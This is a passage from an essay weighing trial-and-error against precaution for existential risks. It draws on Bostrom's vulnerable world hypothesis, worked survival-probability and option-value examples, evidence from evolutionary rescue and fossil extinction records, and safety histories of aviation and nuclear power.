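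Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. After explosions in a few cities, governments would probably have been willing to act, but they would have had to confiscate the world's batteries and glass. In the more optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant police surveillance.

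In this scenario, survivors would know within days what had gone wrong, and the lesson would apply to every other city. But no correction available to them would leave much of civilisation intact. Each explosion would also show anyone who wanted a bomb that the recipe worked, so attackers would learn at least as fast as governments.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question. He claims only that nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

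In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple procedures that are almost impossible to govern and could end humanity or wreck the world. To show that such a recipe could exist unsuspected, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Someone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight, and the fire might consume everything in its path. The inhabitants could live safely for ages and would be in danger only once they understood chemistry.

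Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to find anything so destructive, even if they govern themselves no better than they do now. He adds that physics alone doesn't determine which view is right. For example, whether a new virus can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can fight it. I think this favours resilience more than Nielsen's gloomier examples do, because if ruin depends on the surroundings, people can sometimes change those surroundings, as they did with fire.

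In a later talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes the strategy that Wildavsky defended as "just-in-time", meaning that people mostly allow innovation and respond to problems as they arise. He thinks it has worked well. For every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol, people have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of other innovations. But the strategy works only if institutions can adapt as fast as dangers appear. Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost any task) to speed up science so much that it might quickly uncover recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries to find.

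### The dangers of prevention

If anyone could follow a recipe for mass destruction, preventing its use would require watching everyone. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that a general ability to cope with such inventions would require much stronger global governance and real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention appears.

Defenders of open societies reply that these powers would themselves be a catastrophic risk. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and hold back any technology that might strengthen its opponents, even harmless technology. Governments have carried out many of the deadliest massacres in history, often against their own people. A small group that captured this government would control its surveillance system and weapons, and nobody has yet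 designed a constitution that reliably prevents this.

This objection is strong, and Bostrom's own definitions make it stronger. His 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, but a permanent one would count as an existential catastrophe because it would drastically curtail humanity's potential. A regime that could detect every conspiracy as it formed might last a very long time. Setting one up would therefore be an experiment that people might be unable to reverse, which is what Bostrom warns against with technology.

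The same critics argue that dangerous technologies tend to have antidotes. Strict control of laboratories might stop a bioterrorist, but so might cheap vaccines and better masks. If every danger has an antidote, faster and broader research makes people more likely to find it in time. The weakness in this argument is that an antidote takes time to deploy after it is found. An attacker has to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Even if scientists discovered both on the same day, people would be in danger until the vaccine reached them.

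Some preventive measures do not require a world government. Bostrom mentions background checks on laboratory staff, and suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. A government could repeal such measures if they proved unnecessary. Bostrom warns that they would protect against only some of the possible dangers.

Scientists sometimes give up dangerous research without being forced to. Nielsen describes how researchers had been working towards *mirror bacteria*, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Before anyone had made one, many of them joined in publishing a warning that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and publicly gave up the work. But few people had the skills to make mirror bacteria, and voluntary restraint would be much less useful against a bomb that anyone could build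 from glass and a battery.

### How fast the risk must fall

No policy removes all risk, so it matters how small risks add up. Call the chance that the first trial ends in ruin *p*₁, the chance for the second *p*₂, and so on. If the trials are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the risk stays the same, this product shrinks towards zero, however small the risk is. Over an endless series of trials, it stays above zero only if each risk is below 1 and the risks add up to a finite total. This is because 1 − *p* is very close to e^(−*p*) for a small risk *p*, so the chance of survival is roughly e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero.

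The table compares three societies that each start with a 5 per cent risk of ruin. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real technology.

| Risk of ruin | Survives 50 trials | Survives 200 trials | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every trial | 8% | less than 0.01% | 0% |
| Starts at 5%, falls by a fifth each trial | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 5% divided by the number of the trial | 80% | 74% | 0% |

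A constant 5 per cent risk of ruin is intolerable. A society that accepts it fifty times will probably not survive, even if a large enough benefit might make it look acceptable once.

The third society's risk keeps falling towards zero (5 per cent, then 2.5, then about 1.7), but its risks add up to an infinite total, so it is certain to be ruined eventually. That may take a very long time, as it has about a 49 per cent chance of surviving a million trials. For more than eighty trials it is safer than the second society, because its risk falls faster at the start, so it is the better choice for anyone planning for a few dozen trials. Survival for ever is a useful test of whether a society is really learning, but the early risks matter most over any realistic period.

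Wildavsky could fairly object that the table leaves out the risk of refusing a trial. A society that invents nothing still faces natural dangers, such as a large comet or asteroid. Suppose that a new technology carried a one-off 1 per cent risk of ruin but removed another danger with a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin every year. After about ten years, it would have removed as much risk as it added. The calculation therefore supports refusing a trial only if the trial adds more risk than it removes, or if waiting would make it safer.

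### What accidents teach about ruin

The risk falls by itself in the table, but in practice people have to lower it. In Wildavsky's view, they learn how from smaller failures. How much those failures help depends on how well the lessons from accidents that people survive apply to accidents that they would not survive.

Suppose that the risk of ruin starts at 1 per cent per trial, and that every fifth trial brings an accident that society survives. If people learn enough from each accident to halve the risk of ruin, society has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If they learn only enough to cut the risk by a tenth each time, the chance is about 61 per cent. If they learn nothing about ruin, the chance of survival is also 61 per cent after 50 trials, but falls to 13 per cent after 200 and keeps falling. These figures are again illustrative, but they show that even weak lessons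 can greatly improve the chance of survival if they keep coming and people keep applying them.

The calculation assumes that only learning changes the danger from one trial to the next, which was roughly true of New York's clothing factories. Suppose instead that each trial is a little bigger than the last, so that the risk of ruin grows by 2 per cent of its previous value every time. Over five trials it grows by about 10 per cent, which almost cancels the effect of an accident whose lessons cut it by a tenth. Society then has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving 200 trials, barely better than if the trials had stayed the same size and it had learned nothing.

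Lessons from experience can also fail to transfer at all. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and had long experience of the navy's weapons. Nielsen recounts that Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy's knowledge of explosives was presumably correct, but it came from chemical explosions, and an atomic bomb works by a different process. Small meteors are a much better guide to large ones, because both cause damage in the same way and differ mainly in size.

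Advanced AI could resemble either case. Some researchers fear that there will be a *first critical try*, the first use of an AI system in conditions where its failure would prevent any further attempt. They also fear that experience with weaker systems will not have prepared anyone for it.

### Paying to keep a choice open

When a decision could be an irreversible mistake, it is sometimes best to delay it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for people who don't mind taking risks. Economists call this *option value*.

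A technology that nobody can withdraw once it is in use might have a 0.8 probability of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 0.2 probability of causing a harm of 30. Deploying it now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Never deploying it would be worth 0, so a decision-maker who compared only these two options would deploy it now.

Now suppose that people can wait, but that waiting reduces the benefit by 3, to 7. If they find out in the meantime whether the technology is safe, they will deploy it only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, much more than deploying at once. But if they find out nothing and deploy it anyway, they run the same risk for a smaller benefit. That is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 30 = −0.4, so by then they would do better to give the technology up.

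The value of waiting therefore depends on how likely people are to learn the truth. In this example, if they would drop the technology after learning nothing, waiting beats immediate deployment only when the chance of learning the truth is above about 36 per cent.

People can improve that chance by running a pilot. If a safe pilot reduces the payoff by 1, takes as long as waiting would, and always reveals the truth, it is worth 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, more than twice as much as deploying at once.

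Wildavsky is right that people learn nothing from delay alone. Trial without error, applied strictly, would forbid the pilot too, since a pilot is a trial, and so would give up the 4.6. Bostrom is right that an irrevocable step is worse than its immediate risks suggest, because it removes the chance to act on later knowledge. The pilot's benefit also depends entirely on the pilot being safe. If the possible harm were −1,000 instead of −30, and the pilot itself had a 1 per cent chance of causing it, that chance alone would lower the pilot's expected value by 10 and make it worse than doing nothing.

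A firm can usually pilot an ordinary product safely by selling it in one city, watching what happens and stopping if it causes harm. A safe pilot is much harder to arrange for a technology that spreads by itself or is dangerous only when very many people use it.

### What a record of survival shows

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk, and the obvious source is the past. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy, while an optimist might say it shows there is little to fear. The record of survival can't easily settle the disagreement, because it would be the same whether humanity had been lucky or had never been in danger.

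Estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars rely on how often such events have happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that nobody could find an event in their own planet's past that made it impossible for observers to exist there. They argue that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen, a bias they call the "anthropic shadow".

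Suppose there are two groups of planets with life on them. Over a long period, each planet in the safe group has a 1 per cent chance of being sterilised by some cosmic disaster, and each planet in the dangerous group has a 90 per cent chance. Historians on the surviving planets in both groups will find no such disaster in their past. If each historian treats their own existence as a given, the clean record gives them no evidence about which group their planet belongs to.

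Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that some histories are unobservable but denies that they produce this bias. The bias is supposed to resemble survivorship bias, as when an investor looks only at the funds still in business and so overrates funds in general. One reason to doubt the comparison is that survival may itself be evidence. Someone who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though they could never have observed their own death. If the historian in the example started out thinking the two groups equally likely, and then counted survival as evidence, they would put the probability that their planet was in the safe group at about 91 per cent.

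The player of Russian roulette existed before the game began, but no human existed before the ancient impacts and eruptions that might have prevented our evolution. Whether that difference matters depends on unsettled questions about how people should reason from their own existence. The dispute matters less for technology, because people were alive in 1945 and could have asked whether nuclear weapons would kill everyone by 2026. The fact that the weapons did not is ordinary evidence and needs no special correction.

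The 81 years without such a war are weak evidence, however, about small risks. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would have been under 2 per cent, so a risk that high now looks unlikely. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been about 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent about 92 per cent. The record fits both risks fairly well, although one is ten times the other. Near misses and knowledge of how the weapons are controlled may be better evidence of which is closer to the truth.

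A long safe past is even weaker evidence about dangers that people are only now able to look for. Nielsen discusses the argument that a catastrophically unstable form of matter, such as the fictional "Ice-9", can't be easy to make, because nature would have produced it by accident already. He replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random change would have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen doesn't think Ice-9 is likely to exist, but he observes that new weapons usually come from people who understand something better than before and know where to look.

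## Evidence from extinction, evolution experiments and early human populations

Life on Earth has lasted more than three billion years with nobody to foresee its disasters. Most species that ever existed are extinct, but others were left to replace them. Trial and error can therefore look very successful for life as a whole, but much less so for a single lineage. The comparison with technology depends on which populations survive a severe shock, and whether surviving it makes them any safer in the next one.

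### Evolutionary rescue

In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez, biologists at McGill University, exposed hundreds of yeast populations to concentrations of salt that normally kill yeast. They varied the size of the populations and estimated how often a cell carried a mutation that would let it grow in the salt. Populations below a fairly clear threshold size tended to die out, while larger ones could recover within about 25 generations, because the descendants of a few resistant cells replaced all the others. Biologists call this kind of recovery *evolutionary rescue*.

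The threshold follows from simple probability. Suppose each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of founding a line that can live in the salt. The chance that at least one cell in a population of *N* does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*, which is about 10 per cent for 100,000 cells, 63 per cent for a million and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. The resistant cells get their resistance from a chance mutation, not from learning, and nearly all the others die.

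Larger populations of bacteria also survived more often in an experiment with the antibiotic streptomycin. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that 3 of 47 small populations survived, compared with 25 of 48 that had 7.5 times the volume. But *Surviving environmental change* examines cases where larger populations are more likely to go extinct. A gene that is useless now may become vital later, and in a small population, chance alone can make that gene common before it is needed.

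Speed matters as well as size. For *Adaptation and evolutionary rescue in metapopulations experiencing environmental deterioration* (2011), Bell and Gonzalez used a robot to follow more than 2,000 yeast populations as their surroundings grew saltier. McGill University reports that rescue depended on how severe the change was, how fast it came and how much salt the populations had been exposed to before. The populations could also exchange cells, and contact with populations already under stress made rescue more likely. Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues likewise found that rescue depends on slower change in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change* (2013).

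A population can keep adapting only so fast. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, cites a theoretical estimate of about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, and perhaps much less in very small populations. For a trait that varied as much as men's height, that would be less than a centimetre a generation. If conditions change faster than this for long enough, the population falls further behind and dies out, even though selection acts on it throughout. This is the biological version of the condition that harm must be timely.

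Bell explains that a mutation that protects against one level of stress will often give some protection against a slightly higher level, which can keep a population going until a better mutation arises. Biologists do not know whether rescue from one stress helps a population survive a different kind of stress. The survivors might mutate faster than average and so adapt more easily, or they might be so few and so genetically similar that the next shock drives them extinct.

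Even exposure to mild doses of the same stress does not reliably prepare a population for a lethal dose. For *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, Gonzalez and Bell kept two species of yeast in moderately salty conditions for about a hundred generations before moving them to a lethal salt concentration. This history changed the odds that a population would adapt in time to avoid extinction, but the effect differed between the two species.

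All of this evidence comes from microbes, which breed within hours and live in enormous numbers. There is less evidence from the wild, according to the 2025 review *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*. To estimate a probability of extinction, researchers would have to follow many populations for many generations and then show that the environment had not simply improved. The clearest cases are pests and germs that people have been trying to kill. Bell points out that resistance to antibiotics has evolved almost everywhere, while resistance to vaccines has not. He thinks the main reason is that a vaccinated person's immune system attacks germs while there are still few of them.

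### Whether old lineages are safer

If surviving a crisis made a lineage tougher, old lineages should die out less often than young ones. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, tested the effect of age using fossil records of many groups of organisms. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2017), he had wanted to show that the risk of extinction rises with age, but found that it does not.

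He plotted how many lineages in a group reached each age, using a logarithmic scale. If half of the surviving lineages die out every 10 million years, the points fall on a straight line, and a lineage that has lasted 30 million years is as likely to die out in the next 10 million as a new one. The blog post *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) describes pages of such curves, most of them close to straight, with a few exceptions caused by events such as mass extinctions. The risk differed between groups. Early trilobites, for example, died out about twice as fast as late ones.

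Van Valen explained the pattern with the *Red Queen hypothesis*, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. As a species adapts, its competitors, predators and parasites adapt too, so its improvements never make it safe for long. If he is right, experience protects a species less against opponents that also adapt than against a fixed hazard such as fire.

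Palaeontologists have argued about the law ever since. Van Valen was not very impressed by the early objections, and in *Taxonomic survivorship curves* he conceded only that he had been "a little too lenient" in deciding which data were too poor to use. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) tested the law on individual species of fossil mammals and found that it held in all six of the largest orders. Humans and their extinct relatives may be an exception, with an extinction risk that rises as a species ages, but the data are few and depend on how researchers divide the fossils into species.

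Other work suggests that extinction risk depends on a species' age. *Age-dependent extinction*, Paleosynthesis' summary of research by Saulsbury and colleagues, describes this dependence as widespread, with risk usually highest among young species. Johnson (2025) replies in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* that it is unclear whether this is a general pattern. A University of Zurich study of some 20,000 shark and ray fossils, reported by Nautilus in December 2025, also contradicts the idea that extinction risk is constant.

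Even if older lineages are safer, they may not have become safer over time. Survivorship bias would produce the same pattern if the fragile lineages had died out early. The preprint *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on a large database of marine fossils. In its model, every genus (a group of related species) has a fixed toughness. Each extinction event removes as many genera as the fossil record shows, mostly weak ones, with some luck involved.

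This simple model accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in how well genera of different ages survived. Letting toughness grow or shrink with age hardly improved the fit, and the best estimate of toughness's growth rate was almost zero. In about 57 per cent of the model's extinctions, the genus was tough enough to have survived with average luck. The analysis covers the fossil record as a whole, so particular lineages may still have toughened without this showing in the totals. But it is decent evidence that selection can make a population safer while leaving each surviving member as vulnerable as before.

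Average extinction rates have also declined over the past half a billion years, and *Decline in extinction rates* finds that they fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. The third society in the earlier table of survival chances reduced its risk in the same way and was still certain to be ruined eventually, so this trend would not guarantee survival even if it continued.

### Extinctions that ordinary selection does not prepare for

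The palaeontologist David Raup argued in *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?* (1991) that a very well adapted species can still perish in a mass extinction. Natural selection works on dangers that occur often enough to affect which individuals leave offspring, so species cannot adapt to an asteroid impact that comes once in tens of millions of years. Surviving one may depend on traits that had been irrelevant or had evolved for some other purpose. Raup used the term "wanton extinction" for extinction that is selective but does not favour the traits that help a species in normal times.

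Some plankton, for instance, probably survived the darkness after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago because they happened to be able to form dormant spores, which had helped them through seasons of poor light or scarce nutrients.

The fossil model gives this idea some support, though less than one might expect. Tikhonov and colleagues looked for events that killed genera whose past survival suggested they were tough, and found four that stood out. One was part of the end-Permian crisis, the worst extinction on record, about 250 million years ago. Two others were fairly mild events that killed unusually many very old genera. But in most events, including the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, the victims were not surprising in this way, so surviving earlier crises did help somewhat to predict which genera would survive the next.

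Raup's point is strongest where a danger is both rare and different in kind, as Bostrom thinks most of the serious existential risks are.

### Bet-hedging

Selection does sometimes produce caution. Many desert plants leave some of their seeds dormant in the soil even after good rain. This slows population growth in most years but prevents a single drought from killing all their offspring. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, which means giving up some average success in return for smaller losses in bad years.

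The reason is that populations grow by multiplication. Suppose that nine years in ten are good and the tenth is bad. One type of plant doubles in every good year and dies out in the bad one. Its average growth factor is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, but over ten years its population is multiplied by 2⁹ × 0 = 0. A cautious type that grows by a factor of 1.2 in good years and shrinks to 0.9 of its size in bad ones has a lower average, 1.17, but after ten years it has about 4.6 times as many plants as it started with. The long-run growth factor in the table is the tenth root of ten years' growth.

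| Type of plant | Good year | Bad year | Average factor | Long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks everything | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Cautious every year | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Risks four fifths of its seed | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The last type behaves like the reckless one but leaves a fifth of its seed dormant, and for simplicity we assume that all the dormant seed survives. It does much better than the cautious type, and with these figures a fifth is the best share to hold back. This supports Wildavsky, because it shows that a population can take large risks and prosper if it keeps a reserve that survives bad years. Without a reserve, one bad year can wipe out the population, however well it does on average.

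The cautious type's advantage appears only after a bad year, however. After nine good years in a row, the reckless type has multiplied 512-fold and the cautious type about fivefold, so if they started in equal numbers, reckless plants outnumber cautious ones by about a hundred to one. Anyone who counted the plants then would conclude that recklessness is the better strategy. The rarer the disaster, the longer the reckless type keeps gaining, and if the two types compete for the same ground, the cautious type may die out before the disaster arrives. Firms that save money by skipping precautions against a rare catastrophe can win market share in the same way.

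### Whether frequent disasters made early societies more resilient

Human groups can learn as well as undergo selection, so they might do better than yeast or fossil shellfish. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the widest test so far, comparing 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics over 30,000 years.

Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon dates to estimate how prehistoric populations changed, because more people leave behind more charcoal, bones and other datable remains. Riris and colleagues added up the dates in each region, fitted a curve of steady growth, and defined a downturn as a period when the number of dates fell well below that curve. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. For each one, they measured *resistance* (how little activity fell) and what they called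 *resilience* (how much of the loss the population had made up by the end of the downturn).

Populations that had downturns more often tended to have smaller falls and fuller recoveries. The frequency of downturns accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, so agriculture may have made people more vulnerable at first and given them more practice at recovering. The team suggests that people learned about their land during hard times and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge, but calls this speculation.

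The paper's measure of frequency makes the result harder to interpret. As the paper describes it, the measure divides each downturn's number in its region's sequence by the length of that downturn. A region's fifth downturn therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. So a downturn can count as "frequent" partly because it was short, and short downturns may be shallow just because activity had less time to fall. Later downturns also score higher than earlier ones of the same length, and later populations differed in many ways besides having more experience. Some of the association could come from these features of the measure rather than from learning.

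The team also left out regions with no recorded downturns, which might have shown how populations without such practice fared. In 65 of the 154 cases, there was no clear evidence of what caused the downturn. Radiocarbon dates alone cannot distinguish people who recovered from newcomers who moved into land that earlier inhabitants had left. I read the study as a suggestive result about disasters that regional populations survived, over periods of roughly a century.

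Lessons learned from a frequent danger may not transfer to a slower, larger one, and can even make it worse. The Norse settlers of Greenland responded to the risk of crop failure by relying on a narrow diet of seafood. This helped in the short term but left them more exposed when the North Atlantic cooled over a longer period.

Forests show a similar pattern and a similar limit. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* finds that forests disturbed more often by storms, droughts and other events also grew back faster. But it notes that studies of present-day human damage over short periods have reached the opposite conclusion, and that this damage is often very unlike a natural disturbance.

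### How slowly selection works among human groups

Selection can also act on whole human groups, if those with a useful practice survive and expand while others break up. Boyd and Richerson, who helped develop this theory of *cultural group selection*, worked with Soltis to study whether it could happen fast enough to matter. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) uses ethnographic records of warfare and group extinction in New Guinea to estimate that a single practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

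A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that one group in a hundred has the practice, a fifth of the groups without it disappear in each generation, and all the groups with it survive. The surviving groups then split to fill the gaps, in proportion to their numbers. The practice spreads to 99 groups in a hundred after about 41 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. If only 2 per cent of the groups without it disappear in each generation, the same spread takes more than 11,000 years.

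People rarely have to wait that long, because they can discuss what to do. Boehm (1996), in *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection*, describes nonliterate groups urgently debating the alternatives before they act in an emergency. A group that decides to move camp can adapt in a day, and its neighbours can copy it within a season. The states that passed factory laws after the Triangle fire did something similar on a larger scale. The speed of human adaptation is therefore an argument for learning, and gives little support to the claim that societies can rely on selection.

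### One humanity and many states

Selection also requires many separate units, most of which can be lost. In the streptomycin experiment, 44 of the 47 small populations died, but the experiment still counts as a demonstration of rescue because three survived. Any one of those populations was very likely to die. Humanity is a single population, so selection cannot protect it from extinction.

Defenders of the comparison can reply, as Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice suggests, that humanity contains many firms, cities and states, and that when one fails the others can do something else. Bell and Gonzalez's linked yeast populations offer some support, since cells from one place could help rescue another. This is a good reply for harms that stay where they start, such as a factory fire, a bank failure that does not spread or a bad law in one country. It works best if the firms, cities or states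 differ from one another, can see each other's results and have time to copy what works.

Having many separate units gives much less protection when they share a hidden fault. In the 1840s, Irish farmers worked many separate plots, but most poor families relied on the same variety of potato, and the same blight destroyed it nearly everywhere. Suppose each of a hundred cities has a 1 per cent chance of ruin. If their risks are independent, the chance of losing all of them is negligible. But if the risk comes from a single cause that affects them all, the chance of losing all of them is 1 per cent, the same as if there were only one city.

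When one unit's failure can destroy the others, adding units increases the risk to all of them. If a hundred independent laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of releasing a virus that spreads around the world, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.5 per cent, almost a hundred times the risk from a single laboratory. The hundred laboratories may well discover better safety methods than one would, but they have to do so before any of them releases such a virus.

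## Evidence from the history of dangerous technologies

Unlike yeast, people can work out what caused a failure and warn others before they repeat it. The table rates six cases on the five conditions. Nuclear weapons have two rows because physicists made two calculations with very different stakes. "Yes" under "survivable" means that society survived the harm, even though many people died from it.

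| Case | Survivable | Visible | Timely | Transferable | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes, for large accidents | No, decades apart | Partly | Slowly |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, under containment | No harm seen | Yes, tests came early | Partly | Yes |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Only from 1985 | Barely | Yes | Over about 90 years |
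| Ignition of the atmosphere | No | No | No | No | No |
| Castle Bravo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For later tests only |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Yes, except its origin | Not yet known | Partly | Partly |

### Commercial aviation

In January and April 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. British investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside the fuselage to simulate flights, until the metal split. The fuselage had failed from fatigue (cracking under repeated strain) much sooner than the designers had expected. The manufacturer redesigned the aircraft, and its competitors could use the published findings too.

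Flying has become far safer since the early jets. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimate that between 1968 and 1977 a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million, roughly 39 times lower.

The latest annual figures are mixed. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that the rate of fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, when there were four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights. But deaths rose from 296 to 387. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 260 of the 2025 deaths came from one crash in June, when an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after take-off from Ahmedabad. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025,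 up from seven in 2024.

Airline accidents are so few that a single year is a poor guide to safety. Deaths quadrupled in 2024, from 72 in 2023, according to ICAO (2025). Rates over longer periods are steadier. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026) quotes IATA's head, Willie Walsh, who puts the rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The risk per flight therefore fell by nearly two fifths in about nine years, from an already very low level.

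Aviation has several institutions that turn crashes into safety improvements. Many countries keep accident investigators separate from the regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to a crash. Under international rules, investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. When investigators find a fault in one aircraft, regulators can order every airline that flies the same type to repair the fault.

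Airlines also learn from *near misses*, events that could have become disasters but did not. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew. In 1976 the US government started a system that lets pilots, controllers and others report such events in confidence. NASA runs it because pilots might hesitate to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licences.

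Even aviation's system for learning from accidents can be too slow. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor led an automatic control system to push the nose down repeatedly. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and regulators around the world then grounded the model. The two crashes killed 346 people.

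Aviation shows other signs of strain. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions IATA's concern that late accident investigations are holding back improvements. ICAO, which audits how well countries oversee aviation safety, found that one of their greatest weaknesses was in resolving known problems.

Aviation suits trial and error unusually well, though. A crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, it leaves wreckage and flight recorders to examine, and its lessons apply to hundreds or thousands of nearly identical aircraft. Airlines fly so often that even a rare fault tends to appear soon. But trial and error alone did not make flying this safe. Regulators make manufacturers test a new model thoroughly before it carries passengers, which is closer to the strategy that Morone and Woodhouse describe. Engines and navigation also improved for reasons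 unrelated to accidents, so the falling accident rate does not show how much of the improvement came from learning from crashes. Statistical studies that compare airlines are a better test of that.

### Nuclear power

A near miss also preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged the company to send clearer instructions to its customers. It still had not done so in March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open on another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island. There the operators took more than two hours to find the problem, and about half of the core melted.

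The nuclear industry learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists control-room simulators built to match each plant, plant-by-plant risk models and new emergency instructions among the changes that followed. American operators also founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, operators worldwide formed a similar association, and engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same Soviet design. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors, has pushed designers towards plants that can cool themselves for long periods without mains electricity or diesel generators.

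To find out whether any of this reduced the risk, Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 accidents and lesser incidents and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. They focused on events that cost at least $20 million, because records of smaller ones are incomplete. The number of these events per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. It has since been roughly stable at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or around one a year worldwide.

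The median cost of these events fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest losses became far larger. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) expands the list to 216 events, with Chernobyl and Fukushima accounting for 84 per cent of the total damage.

The costs after 1980 roughly follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which very large events are rare but not nearly as rare as one might expect. The share of events that cost more than *x* million dollars, counting only those above 20 million, is

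(*x* / 20)^(−0.55)

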